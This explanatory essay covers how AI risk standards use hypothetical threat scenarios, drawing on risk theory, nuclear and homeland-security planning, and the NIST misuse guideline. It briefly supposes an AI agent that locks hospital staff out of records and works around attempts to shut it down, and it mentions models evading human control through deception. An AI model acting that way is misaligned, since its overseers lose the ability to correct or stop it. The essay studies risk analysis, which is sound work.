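# Hypothetical Threat Scenarios in AI Risk Standards and Guidance

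## What a threat scenario contains and what it is used for

A threat scenario describes a series of steps by which an actor, or an AI system itself, causes harm. People who write safety rules for AI use such scenarios to decide which dangers a developer has to look for, what it should test and when a model needs stronger safeguards. Much of this work concerns harm that has not happened yet, so the drafters have to imagine it in some detail and debate whether they have imagined it well, rather than simply count past cases.

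In a simple scenario, a criminal group that wants money picks a hospital because a hospital cannot stay offline for long. The group uses an AI model to write emails that look like ordinary messages from a supplier, and an employee opens one. The group gets into the hospital's network and spreads ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays. Doctors lose access to patient records, operations are delayed, ambulances drive to other hospitals, and some patients get worse in the meantime.

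The actor here is the criminal group, with its motive, money and skills. The chain of tasks runs from choosing the hospital to collecting the ransom. The relevant model capability is writing convincing messages, which in this version helps with only one of these tasks. The group still has to find its own way through the network and get paid without being caught. The harm is the injury to patients, plus the ransom and the cost of repair. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline for developers from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, describes a "threat profile" with much the same four parts.

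If one part changes, the scenario usually changes too. The institute gives the example of a model that finds software flaws automatically. A criminal organisation and a nation state might use it in different ways, so this one capability needs two profiles. The order of the tasks also matters. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the institute's parent body, defines a threat scenario in its glossary as a set of events tied to one or more threat sources and "partially ordered in time". The hospital's attackers can write their emails and prepare their ransomware in either order, but they must do both before they lock the files.

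### Risk as a list of scenarios

A scenario alone does not tell anyone how worried to be. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, split the idea of risk into three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens? Each scenario s then comes with a likelihood p and a consequence x, and the risk is the whole set of these triplets:

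R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Kaplan and Garrick preferred to express risk as a curve rather than with the common formula "probability times consequence". For each level of damage, the analyst adds up the probabilities of all scenarios at least that bad and plots the sum. The formula gives the same result for a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths as for the certainty of one death, though few people would call them the same risk.

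Because the curve sums over the listed scenarios, a risk estimate depends on who wrote the list. Leaving a scenario out is the same as giving it a probability of zero. If the other numbers are right, the omission can only make the risk look smaller. Kaplan and Garrick give the example of a man in Los Angeles who had a rattlesnake in his mailbox. If asked whether it was risky to reach inside, he would have said "of course not", which would have been correct for the scenarios on his list, since none included a snake.

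Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 analysis of American nuclear plants, questioned whether its results could be trusted, since any written list of scenarios is finite and the true list is infinite. Kaplan and Garrick agreed that the list is always incomplete but did not accept this as a reason not to build reactors, because an analysis of any alternative would have the same gap. They proposed adding an entry called "other" for all the scenarios nobody has thought of, and estimating its probability from the evidence that no such event has occurred so far.

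For an old technology, a long record without a given type of event can be strong evidence that such events are rare. If they occurred at random, on average once every hundred reactor-years, the probability of seeing none in a thousand reactor-years would be about 0.00005. An analyst who sees none can therefore fairly conclude that they are rarer than once every hundred reactor-years. By contrast, if a type of AI misuse occurred at random once a year on average, the probability of seeing none in a model's first six months on sale would be about 0.61, so seeing none is very weak evidence that the misuse is rarer. The "other" entry still belongs on the list for AI, but analysts have little evidence for filling it in.

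Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, acknowledge that it is very difficult to list every scenario for models with so many uses, and they want analysts to concentrate on the scenarios that contribute most to the total risk. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) similarly advises putting the most severe and most probable harms first. This is sensible but a little circular, because ranking scenarios this way requires rough values of p and x for each one, including those that are then set aside.

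### Scenarios, forecasts, categories, incidents and tests

A forecast attaches a probability or a date to an event, such as a 70% chance that criminals will use AI against a hospital before the end of next year. A scenario explains how the event could happen, which a forecast need not do, and it can be worth preparing for even when it is unlikely. The AI Safety Institute asks developers first to forecast what a planned model will be able to do, using evidence from existing models, and then to write threat profiles based on that forecast.

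A risk category, such as "cyber misuse", has no actor or steps, so nobody can use it to work out which step a safeguard would block. An incident report has both, but it covers a single past event with one victim. Incidents are a good basis for writing scenarios, and an incident that doesn't fit any entry in a list of scenarios shows that the list was incomplete.

Tests are easier to confuse with scenarios because developers often derive one from the other. A test might measure how well a model writes deceptive emails. The result is relevant to one step of the hospital scenario, but it doesn't show whether any group wants to attack, whether the hospital has backups, or how many patients would suffer. Touzet and colleagues treat a capability score as an input to a risk estimate, which has to be expressed in units of harm and likelihood. They describe a 2025 study by Murray as one attempt to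 get from such scores to risk estimates. Murray showed cybersecurity experts progressively harder tasks that a model could solve and asked how likely attackers with such a model would be to complete a given step of an attack. The answers are expert judgements, and each covers only one step.

### Misuse, accident and loss of control

The hospital story is a case of misuse, in which somebody deliberately uses the model to do harm. In an accident, nobody intends harm. For example, a model the hospital uses to sort arriving patients might mistake a heart attack for heartburn. In a loss-of-control scenario, an AI system acts against the direction of the people responsible for it, and they cannot readily stop or correct it. For example, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on computers by itself) that maintains the hospital's network might lock the staff out of the records in pursuit of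 some goal and work around their attempts to shut it down.

These cases can overlap. For example, a scenario may start as misuse but become a different case if a criminal's AI agent goes far beyond what the criminal asked for.

The word "threat" draws attention to misuse. Touzet and colleagues treat threat modelling as the branch of risk modelling that usually assumes an adversary who intends harm. For that reason, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses the term "risk pathway modeling" instead, since some AI risks have no clear threat actor. An analyst who always begins by asking "who is the attacker?" will miss scenarios such as the mis-sorted patient. The U.S. AI Safety Institute deliberately leaves accidents out of its draft. Its definition of a dual-use model mentions the evasion of human control through deception, but the draft aims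 to manage deliberate misuse.

Keeping the kinds apart is also useful in practice, because a single trend in "AI risk" could hide two opposite ones. Wisakanto and colleagues, cited by Touzet and colleagues, distinguish hazards that arise because a system is very capable from hazards that arise because it fails. Better models should make the heartburn mistake rarer, but they could also make the criminal group more dangerous and the runaway agent harder to stop.

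### Marginal risk and uplift

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what actors could already do without it. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, it is the difference between the risk curves with and without the model. Criminals can already attack hospitals without AI, but a model may make attacks more likely by enabling more groups to carry them out, or make the consequences worse by helping each attack spread further. The AI Safety Institute limits its draft to this added risk and tells developers to account for the tools attackers already have.

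Uplift, a narrower idea, is the improvement in a person's performance at a task when a model helps. Large uplift does not guarantee large marginal risk. Suppose the model doubles the number of employees who open the group's emails. This hardly matters if the group could already get in with stolen passwords, but if getting in was the one step where it always failed, even a small improvement there could make the plan work. The method of Rodriguez and colleagues, as summarised by Touzet and colleagues, follows this logic. It involves choosing representative cyberattacks, finding the steps that hold attackers back, and measuring how much AI cuts the cost of those steps.

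Much of the debate about marginal risk concerned open models, whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) sets out six steps for assessing their marginal risk. The analyst specifies the threat model, examines the existing risk and then the existing defences in a world without open models, presents evidence of the added risk, judges how hard it would be to defend against, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. The paper applies these steps to two kinds of misuse and reaches different results, so a single verdict on open models would not fit both. The marginal risk was low for one, with several defences available, but already considerable for the other, where plausible defences looked hard.

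The baseline for comparison is hard to choose. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting convened by Columbia, gives two candidates: closed models and pre-existing technologies. A new open model might add considerable risk compared with a search engine but almost none compared with a closed model already on the market. If every developer compares its product with the latest rival, each release can look harmless while the total risk keeps rising. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that a comparison on release day does not establish how much harm the model could enable later, because users can train the safeguards out of a downloaded model. It adds that most current evaluations do not systematically measure models against a baseline.

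An estimate of marginal risk is not enough to decide whether to release a model. The 2024 paper on open models states that its six steps do not weigh the benefits of release or the downsides of holding a model back.

### Illustration and design case

A scenario in a rulebook can serve two purposes. One is to illustrate a rule that would apply even without the scenario. For example, a guideline might tell developers to test for cyber misuse and mention the hospital attack as an example. If real criminals turn out to prefer phone calls to emails, the example is out of date, but the instruction to test for cyber misuse still applies.

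As a design case, the scenario is what the safeguards have to withstand. Suppose a developer builds a filter to catch requests for deceptive supplier emails, and a rule counts the model as safe if the filter works. If the group uses phone calls instead, it avoids the filter, and the developer's records still show a pass. An exaggerated scenario also does harm, for example by leading the developer to block messages that real suppliers send to hospitals.

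Nuclear regulators have long used design cases. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses a "design-basis threat", which describes the attackers a plant's security system must be able to stop and their capabilities. The NRC requires plant operators to defend against these attackers with "high assurance". In the process that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) describes, a state assesses the threats it faces and uses the results to define design-basis threats for particular materials, facilities or activities. Operators then write attack scenarios for their own sites. An error in the state's assessment therefore carries through to the security measures at those sites.

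Engineers do the same for accidents. They choose a limited set of severe but credible events, such as a burst cooling pipe, make pessimistic assumptions and check whether the plant stays within fixed limits, which gives a pass or fail result. The method is attractive because a regulator can enforce it and nobody needs to agree on the probability of a burst pipe. The pessimistic assumptions also add a safety margin, which protects the plant if the real event is somewhat worse than the one assumed.

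The Fukushima Daiichi accident of 2011 shows the limits of such a margin. According to the IAEA's 2015 report on the accident, the plant's designers had estimated earthquakes and tsunamis mainly from historical records, and Japanese scientists did not consider a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off that coast credible. Both the shaking and the waves went well beyond the design assumptions. The margins for shaking were generous, and the IAEA found no sign that the shaking had damaged the main safety features, but the margins for flooding were smaller. The flooding caused the first three layers of protection to fail at the same time, although each layer is supposed to hold if another fails.

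Before the accident, the operator had already calculated a better scenario. This trial calculation used a different model of the tsunami's source, proposed in 2002, and gave flood levels similar to those of March 2011. The operator was still evaluating the result and had taken no additional measures. *The Fukushima accident was preventable* points out that a tsunami of about the same height hit the Onagawa plant, which survived. The difference in outcome therefore depended partly on what each plant had prepared for.

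AI adds a further difficulty. Engineers can use physics to predict how a reactor will respond to a burst pipe, but developers don't understand the inner workings of a large model well enough to make similar predictions. Touzet and colleagues conclude that this opacity is an obstacle to strong pass-or-fail assurances. A design case for AI can therefore fail because the scenario was wrong or because the safeguard behaved differently in the real attack than in the test.

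The two uses are also easy to confuse. The AI Safety Institute offers its practices as non-exhaustive examples, but it also suggests that developers record which tasks they used to evaluate each threat profile. A profile written to explain a danger can become the specification for a test in a later document.

### How strongly the documents bind

Technical standards are agreed procedures from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Companies usually adopt them by choice, though a contract or law can make them compulsory. ISO 31000 covers risk management in any organisation, and ISO/IEC 23894 covers risk management for AI. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) observe that the AI standards mostly address narrow systems and largely predate general-purpose models.

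The AI Safety Institute describes its guidelines as voluntary and lets developers meet the same objectives by other means. By law, however, a nuclear operator must defend against the NRC's hypothetical attackers even if it finds them implausible. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI falls between the two, because companies choose whether to sign it, but signatories commit to model systemic risks.

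Company frameworks are policies in which a developer states what it will do if its models reach certain levels of ability. The developer can change its policy, and outsiders can enforce it only where a law or contract allows them to. In the simplest case, the developer also chooses the scenario, runs the test and decides whether the model passed.

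## How scenario-based planning reached AI policy

After the attacks of September 2001, the US government wanted to measure how well prepared the country was for another catastrophe, so it had to choose which catastrophes to plan for. Officials described fifteen in the National Planning Scenarios, worked out what police forces, hospitals and fire departments would need to do in each, and tied federal money to the result. NIST's draft guideline on misuse cites these scenarios, which documents a link between the exercise and AI policy. Other precedents, such as the design-basis threat in nuclear security, resemble parts of AI policy, but any link is not as clearly documented.

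### From fifteen scenarios to a list of capabilities

In December 2003, President George W. Bush ordered the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to set a national preparedness goal with measurable targets. The order covered "all hazards", meaning natural disasters and accidents as well as terrorism. In *Homeland Security and Capabilities-Based Planning*, Caudle (2005) traced DHS's efforts to carry out the order and showed that the department took its method from the Pentagon.

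Much of the thinking behind capabilities-based planning came from Paul Davis at RAND, a research organisation that advises the US military. Goss (2005), in *Building a Contingency Menu*, explains that planners who use this method ask "what could the threat do?" instead of "who is the threat?" They then look for abilities that would help in many situations and fit the budget. For example, the ability to treat hundreds of burn patients helps a city whether the fire was arson or an accident.

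DHS still needed specific scenarios to plan against, and the Homeland Security Council, a White House body, supplied fifteen. Four involved chemicals, three involved disease, and two concerned food and farm animals. The other six were a nuclear explosion, a radiological attack, a home-made bomb, a cyberattack, a major earthquake and a major hurricane.

The council described fifteen scenarios as the smallest number that would test the full range of response capabilities. It left out industrial accidents, transport accidents and the more frequent natural disasters, because responders already had good plans for them or would need only abilities the scenarios already called for. The council claimed that the omitted disasters would not require anything new, not that it had listed most of the ways a disaster could happen. DHS later went further and argued that anyone able to respond to these scenarios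 should be able to respond to any emergency.

Next, at a workshop in June 2004, DHS and its experts drew up tasks for every scenario except the cyberattack. DHS then combined them into a Universal Task List, which had about 1,800 entries by April 2005. Each entry specified what someone had to do but not how to do it.

DHS then picked out the critical tasks, those without which the whole response would fail, and asked what capability each required. A capability is a combination of people, plans, equipment and training. In its worked example, the home-made bomb, DHS estimated that about 1,100 tasks applied and that 71 were critical. One critical task was to find, defuse and dispose of explosive devices. Responders might have to do this amid fire, toxic smoke and unstable buildings, so the capability they needed was a bomb squad with the right equipment, staff and certification.

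These capabilities went into the Target Capabilities List, which had 36 entries in 2005. DHS (2007) later published a version with 37 entries, along with a task list shortened to about 1,600 tasks. The number of scenarios stayed the same.

The last step was to measure preparedness. A 2004 draft proposed a scorecard with eight mission areas, such as victim care, down one side and seven elements of preparedness, such as training, along the other. Assessors would rate states and cities using labels such as "capable" or "partially capable". DHS planned to group local governments into tiers and let them spend federal grants only on the capabilities listed for their tier. A scenario about a bombing could therefore affect what a county was allowed to buy with grant money. The Congressional Research Service, in *The National Preparedness System*, described the scenarios as "examples" of catastrophes,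 but also said that state and local agencies were expected to be able to handle them.

### Terrorism, Katrina and the mild pandemic

At a workshop in October 2004, state and local officials overwhelmingly supported having a national goal, but many thought the process was rushed and the task list was too large to use in the field. They also argued that most places would never face a large terrorist attack. Some feared that courts would treat the lists as a standard of care, so that a town sued after a disaster would have to explain why it had not done everything on them. DHS replied that nobody expected a town to perform every task and that each should choose the tasks that fit its role.

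The complaint about terrorism concerned the choice of scenarios, since only the earthquake, the hurricane and an influenza pandemic had natural causes. In a companion article, *Homeland Security Capabilities-Based Planning* (2005), Caudle pointed out that DHS was assuming that preparing for terrorism would also prepare a city for everything else. She wrote that many people would start with the more probable disasters and scale up.

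The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that terrorist attacks and other disasters require similar capabilities for response and recovery, and differ most in those required for prevention. DHS's assumption was therefore fairly sound for ambulance crews and rescue teams, but this does not show that the money was well divided. All of the prevention capabilities were about terrorism, and DHS directed most first-responder grants towards it, following laws and presidential directives.

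To defend that division, DHS would have needed some estimate of how likely the events were. Caudle found no well-defined risk assessment beyond the scenarios themselves, and *First responders criticize fed priorities* (Nextgov, 2005) reported that GAO had reached a similar conclusion that July. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, DHS had scenarios and their consequences but no usable probabilities.

Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast the following month. The fifteen scenarios already included a major hurricane. The White House's later review, quoted in DomPrep, a publication for emergency managers, called the scenarios useful for starting discussions but concluded that they "do not fully anticipate some of the worst disaster scenarios" and recommended harder ones. According to the CDC, the national public health agency, DHS drew on the Katrina reports, among other sources, to set the priorities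 in its later guidelines.

The DomPrep article, published early in the COVID-19 pandemic, makes a similar complaint about the influenza scenario. It notes that people usually cite 87,000 deaths for it, whereas a 2006 federal plan expected a modern pandemic to kill between 200,000 and 2 million Americans. It also objects that the scenario assumed few workers outside health care would stay home, although other government guidance used absence rates of up to 40%.

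COVID-19 later killed more than a million people in the United States. It was not influenza, and the deaths were spread over several years, but the comparison still favours the higher range. The article's own worst case was less accurate. It included widespread looting and violence and truck drivers refusing to deliver food, but American food supplies mostly held up. Critics of a mild scenario can be right about its death toll and still propose an alternative that is less realistic in other ways.

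Tyszkiewicz, McCleskey and Miller (2012) argued in *Updating the National Planning Scenarios* that choosing a credible set of scenarios may be a "wicked problem". Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber used this term in the 1970s for planning problems that no formula can solve, because people's judgements depend on their own values and goals. A coastal city and a farming state, for example, could agree on every fact about hurricanes and cattle disease and still want different scenarios. Tyszkiewicz and her co-authors recommended that DHS keep revising the scenarios and make them adaptable to the needs of each level of government.

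Following this advice could make it harder to measure preparedness across the whole country, which is partly why DHS wanted a common set of scenarios. If every state plans for a different disaster, a score of "capable" may not mean the same thing in Ohio as it does in Florida.

### The case for the scenarios, and what replaced them

Mayer, a former DHS official, and Carafano defended the scenarios in *National Disaster Planning Slowed by Inadequate Interagency Process* (2007). They explained that DHS intended the scenarios as illustrations from which planners could work out what they needed for a wide range of catastrophes, not as predictions of the next attack. In one example that supports this, an assistant secretary of defense had to deal with many of the issues during exercises in 2005 that the government later faced in Hurricane Katrina, including the legal basis on which it could deploy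 troops.

Mayer and Carafano also argued against more extreme scenarios. Shortly before Katrina, the Homeland Security Council had begun separate exercises for cabinet members. One combined two nearly simultaneous nuclear explosions with a Category Five hurricane on the East Coast and a magnitude 8.0 earthquake on the West Coast. A senior official compared these exercises to the Book of Revelation. Mayer and Carafano thought participants learned only things that were obvious beforehand or that no Congress would pay to fix, such as the lack of 20,000 spare hospital beds for burn victims.

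The White House review and this defence can be reconciled. A scenario is useful for planning if it goes somewhat beyond what responders can already manage, because they can then see which resource runs out first. Katrina exposed scenarios that were too easy, while the cabinet exercises were so hard that every resource ran out at once.

Mayer and Carafano's main recommendation is harder to reconcile with their defence. They wanted the government to require every federal department to draw all its exercises from the fifteen scenarios, so that lessons from one exercise would carry over to others. But if the scenarios are only illustrations, agencies have good reason to practise with other cases too, at least to check whether capabilities built around the fifteen work in them.

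In 2011 President Barack Obama replaced Bush's order with a new directive, and a new national goal set out 31 "core capabilities" in place of the 37 target capabilities. From 2012 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) asked states and large cities to do a Threat and Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment. The method still starts from scenarios, but states and cities now choose their own, based on the threats and hazards that concern them most. They describe how each would affect their area and set their own capability targets. This answered the "one size fits all" complaint but made results hard to compare again. In 2018 FEMA introduced standard wording for the targets so that it could combine the results.

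### The attacker fixed by a regulator

The NRC sets one design-basis threat for all American nuclear power plants rather than allowing local choice. The public version of the rule describes well-trained, dedicated attackers who may have help from an insider and may use a vehicle bomb. The NRC withholds the number of attackers and other details, and it tests plants with mock assaults.

This gives operators and inspectors clarity that DHS's scorecard did not. But the regulator considers more than evidence about attackers when it decides which attacks a company must defend against. When the NRC updated its rule in 2007, it left out attacks with large aircraft because it considered protection against them the federal government's job, not that of a company's guards. That decision was about who should pay for a defence, so it is weak evidence of whether terrorists would attempt such an attack.

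Congress's auditors reported in 2006 that NRC staff had removed some weapons from their proposed threat after hearing from the nuclear industry. The auditors thought this sequence made it appear that the NRC was basing the threat on what companies could reasonably defend against instead of what attackers could do, though they did not conclude that the industry had dictated the rule.

AI threat scenarios only resemble the design-basis threat. Writers on AI risk such as Touzet and colleagues draw openly on nuclear practice, but their paper is a proposal. A developer that picks its own scenarios and safeguards is also in a different position from a nuclear plant operator, which does not write the description of the attackers it must defend against.

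### What the Pentagon found out about fixed scenario sets

DHS had borrowed a method that the Pentagon adopted to get away from fixed scenarios. During the 1990s the Pentagon planned its forces mainly around two wars, one against Iraq and one against North Korea. Caudle writes that such official scenarios came to serve as specifications. If the armed forces could fight those wars, planners had little reason to change existing programmes, and they largely ignored other possibilities. In 2001 the Pentagon announced that it would focus more on how an enemy might fight and less on who or where the enemy might be.

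Planners still needed examples and found it hard to agree on them. Goss describes a series of exercises in 2002, later known as the "Nine Scenarios", in which the Pentagon and other agencies tried to settle who would do what in an attack on the United States. Participants could not agree which attacks were likely and ended up with nine very broad cases, such as "attack on a port", plus many variations. They made little progress on the plans because they kept arguing about the scenarios.

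Goss concluded that planning from scenarios produces plans only for the scenarios chosen. He wanted planners to list what any attacker could do and to set a minimum and maximum for each type of threat. This would have avoided some arguments about which terrorist group would strike next. But someone still has to write the list, and it can have gaps too.

Since 2002 the Pentagon has also had a formal process for writing shared scenarios for all the armed services. In a 2019 monograph for the U.S. Army War College, Michael Fitzsimmons, who had taken part in this work, examined why it had less influence than its founders had hoped. The managers of the process insisted that the scenarios were "just starting points for analysis", but the armed services fought over every assumption because they knew that many analysts would never change them.

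The early scenarios came with alternative settings for important variables, so that analysts could see whether a result changed under other assumptions. Officials dropped these alternatives in 2005 to shorten the documents, after finding that analysts were not using them. Some participants saw this as giving up on the main purpose of the exercise, which was to deal with uncertainty.

In 2011, budget cuts forced the Pentagon to rethink which wars it could afford to prepare for. It had just completed a new set of linked scenarios meant for such questions. But the two offices that led the early analysis, both of which had helped run the scenario process, decided to use current war plans and data from current operations instead. Fitzsimmons judges that the scenarios had little effect on the strategy published in 2012, but credits them with helping officials develop particular weapons and programmes,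 where a large amount of agreed detail is an advantage.

Mazarr, Best and colleagues (2019) reached a compatible conclusion in *The U.S. Department of Defense's Planning Process*, a RAND study for the Army. They found the process sound in concept but too slow and too narrow. A full cycle, from first draft to the start of detailed analysis, often took 18 to 24 months. The approved scenarios were "fragile point estimates of possible futures", meaning a small change in an assumption could make them a poor guide. They recommended a small team to constantly produce rough, simple scenarios, from which leaders could choose a few for full study.

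Both studies rely mostly on history and on conversations with planners. Mazarr and colleagues acknowledge that no objective measure can show that one planning process is better than another. Caudle reports that Canada's defence department preferred a small set of scenarios because, with so many uncertainties, a longer list might not make its plans more precise. That argument is reasonable and may be right for scenarios that each take a year to write, but it is weaker against rough ones that a team can produce in an afternoon.

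### Three hypothetical cases about AI

People working on AI began to write scenarios well before governments had rules for the most capable models. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and colleagues, grew out of a workshop in Oxford. It covers digital, physical and political security, and considers only technology that existed or was plausible within five years. In one of its several short stories, attackers use AI to study the online profile of a woman who manages security robots, find out that she likes model trains, and send her an infected brochure about them. In another, assassins slip a cleaning robot with a hidden bomb into a government ministry, where it sweeps the floors until it recognises the minister's face and explodes. In a third, a government uses AI to predict who will cause trouble and arrests a man who had planned a protest.

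These stories have most of the parts of a threat scenario but give no probabilities. They are illustrations rather than design cases, because the report's recommendations, such as learning from how computer security specialists handle dangerous findings, would make sense without the stories.

Later AI rules address cyberattacks and surveillance, as the 2018 report did, but this overlap does not show that the report influenced them. Both were established concerns before the report appeared, and drafters could have picked them up from many other sources. Showing influence would require a drafting record or citation that connects a specific rule to one of the report's scenarios.

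In *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022), Fabio Urbina and colleagues tested a misuse scenario instead of only describing one. Urbina worked for a small American company that used AI to search for new medicines, and a Swiss government laboratory had invited the company to speak about possible misuse. The company's software normally avoided toxic molecules. As a thought experiment, the researchers made it favor them instead, and in under six hours it proposed about 40,000 molecules that it scored as highly toxic, including some known chemical weapons.

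The researchers did not make any of the molecules, and the toxicity scores for the new ones were predictions. The experiment is therefore evidence only about the design step, and it does not show whether anyone could have produced or used the molecules. It was still more informative than a hypothetical scenario because it demonstrated that the software could design them.

In October 2023 a US executive order on AI, since revoked, singled out models that could make it substantially easier for non-experts to design or acquire chemical weapons. The 2022 experiment dealt with the same subject, but the order cites no research, so any link between them is conjecture. The two cases also differ, because Urbina and his colleagues were experts with specialised software, while the order was concerned with what a general model could do for people without expertise.

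The same month, the UK Government Office for Science published five scenarios in *Future Risks of Frontier AI* (2023). They describe the world in 2030 and differ in how capable AI has become, who controls it, how safe it is, how widely people use it and how well countries cooperate. In the "Wild West" scenario, many developers release AI tools and criminals use them heavily. In another, AI progress disappoints and most people lose interest.

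These scenarios describe conditions under which many threats could arise, whereas the hospital attack and the home-made bomb each follow one attacker through a series of steps. Without those steps, nobody could use the scenarios directly to decide what to test a model for, but a minister could use them to ask whether a policy would still work if AI turned out to be much more or much less capable than expected.

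The UK government released the five scenarios as background for the AI Safety Summit it hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Attending countries signed a declaration that mentions risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology, but it is not binding and does not refer to the scenarios. There is therefore a documented link between the scenarios and the summit, but not between the scenarios and any rule.

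## How the NIST draft guidelines turn scenarios into recommendations

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Department of Commerce to write guidelines for testing powerful AI models. The new AI Safety Institute at NIST, a Commerce agency, took on the job. It published a first draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1) in July 2024 and a second in January 2025. Both drafts recommend that developers start from threat profiles. The second adds 28 pages of appendices on chemical, biological and cyber misuse.

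### The order's three examples

The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters (weights) and works in many contexts. The model also had to perform very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it did. A model met the definition even if its developer added filters to keep users from its dangerous abilities.

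The order gave three examples of such performance. A model might make it substantially easier for non-experts to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, or evade human control through deception or by hiding what it is doing. These examples are incomplete as scenarios. The weapons example names an actor but no steps, the cyber example gives a method but no actor, and the evasion example doesn't need a human attacker.

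The AI Safety Institute developed two scenarios at length, chemical and biological misuse in Appendix D and cyber misuse in Appendix E. Radiological and nuclear weapons are on its list of misuse scenarios but have no appendix. The institute also added a harm that already occurs, the generation of sexual images of children and of real people who have not consented.

Evasion of human control, the order's third example, got much less attention. The introduction to the July 2024 draft listed "aid deception and obfuscation" among misuse risks, but that is a different idea, since a model that aids deception may only be helping a fraudster. The institute removed the phrase in January. The glossary still includes the order's example, but neither draft develops it into a scenario. That fits the drafts' focus on deliberate misuse. However, a developer could follow every practice in the document and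 never examine this danger, even though it is one of the three in the definition that sets the document's scope.

The definition is also hard to apply. In *Comments on the Initial Public Draft of NIST AI 800-1*, Schuett, Williams and colleagues (2024) of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) estimated that at least 180 released models met the criteria for size and training. They thought that few of these, if any, presented serious risks at the time, but worried that companies might be overly cautious. They asked the institute to list some models that clearly fall under the definition, such as any trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and some that clearly do not, such as image-only models. The January draft does not include either list.

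### From a forecast to a safeguard

The institute groups its advice under seven objectives, each with suggested practices. To see how they fit together, suppose a developer applies them to the ransomware attack on a hospital.

Before training a model, the developer starts by collecting evidence about proxy models, which are released models that resemble the planned one. The evidence covers how often criminals misuse them, how much they help with harmful tasks and how well their safeguards work. For example, criminals might already use a proxy model to write convincing emails, but the model might be unable to navigate a company's network once inside. The developer then estimates how much better its own model will be and how uncertain that estimate is. The AI Safety Institute advises testing the model more often during development if it might need stronger safeguards.

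The developer uses this forecast to write the threat profile. A model expected to help only with the emails matters at one step of the attack, but if the developer expects the model to find its way through the network too, it matters at two, and the group needs fewer skilled people. Any ability the developer fails to foresee will be missing from the profile. To reduce this risk, the institute recommends basing profiles on real data, case studies or expert opinion, and planning how to add new ones. It also suggests letting outside experts experiment with unfinished versions of the model to look for other kinds of misuse.

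Next the developer estimates how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. The developer considers how many such groups exist, what motivates them, which tools they already have and how well hospitals can defend themselves. The institute also suggests keeping a record that compares past predictions for proxy models with what those models actually did. This record could show whether a developer's scenarios regularly overstate or understate the harm, but it would miss any misuse that nobody detected.

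The developer then matches safeguards to the abilities it is worried about, weighing their benefits and drawbacks, and plans what to do if the safeguards prove inadequate. It also considers whether someone could steal the model. If safety depends on keeping the weights secret, NIST advises against developing the model until the risk of unauthorised access is low enough.

Testing can begin with cheap, easy tasks. A model that cannot navigate a simple practice network is unlikely to navigate a hospital's network, so the developer may not need a more expensive test. If the result is unclear or worrying, the developer moves on to a more realistic task. Appendix C sorts the possible tasks by how closely they resemble the real misuse.

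The institute also recommends red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker and try to get past the safeguards. If they work on a proxy task instead of a harmful one, the proxy should be at least as easy as the real one, because testers who fail at an easier task would probably fail at the harder one too.

If the remaining risk is too high, the developer considers delaying the release or limiting who gets access. The institute suggests leaving a margin of safety, partly because attackers keep learning after release. The developer then monitors for misuse and uses what it finds to revise its profiles.

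The developer decides what is good enough at almost every stage, including how much risk to tolerate and which evidence shows that a safeguard is adequate. The institute sets no numbers for either. Two companies could write the same hospital profile, reach opposite decisions about release and both claim to have followed the guideline. The institute has a reasonable defence, because methods for measuring misuse are immature. It warns that testers may lack an attacker's time or expertise and that test results may not carry over to real situations. A precise threshold based on such measurements could be wrong. But leaving these decisions to developers also makes it hard for an outsider to show that a developer has applied the guideline badly.

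### Actors, scenarios and barriers in Appendix D

For chemical and biological misuse, the AI Safety Institute separates states, which often have expert scientists and specialised facilities, from non-state actors. It then gives three illustrative non-state actors:

- an organised violent group with several members, some funding and possibly access to relevant facilities
- an individual with advanced scientific expertise, such as a PhD in a relevant field
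- a lone actor or small group with malicious intent but limited expertise and resources

Developers can compare these actors by their scientific experience, the time they have, their ability to get materials, and their ability to use AI models, including getting around a model's safeguards.

The draft guidelines also include three high-level scenarios. In the first, an actor acquires or releases a known biological agent that can spread from person to person and could start an epidemic. In the second, the actor uses a known chemical, or a biological agent that does not spread this way, against a crowded place such as a transport hub. The third involves an enhanced or entirely new agent.

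Combining these actors and scenarios gives nine pairs, not counting states. The institute offers the scenarios only as a starting point and refers developers to the National Planning Scenarios for more specific examples. None of the institute's three scenarios mentions an attack on crops or livestock, although two of the fifteen planning scenarios involved food or farm animals. This is a little odd, because the appendix includes damage to animal and plant health when discussing an attack's severity.

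The institute then asks what stops these actors today. Technical barriers include missing laboratory skills and difficulty working out why an experiment failed. Operational barriers include the need for money and equipment, and suppliers' checks on customers and orders. Motivational barriers include fear of being identified and the belief that the project is too difficult. A model can explain a laboratory procedure, although it cannot supply the laboratory. It may also encourage someone to try by making a complicated process look manageable, an effect that a test of factual knowledge would not measure.

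Developers consider three factors when deciding which scenarios to study in detail: severity, which is the harm if the attack succeeds; counterfactual effect, which is the risk the model adds; and the likelihood that models will become able to help actors overcome a barrier within the period under assessment.

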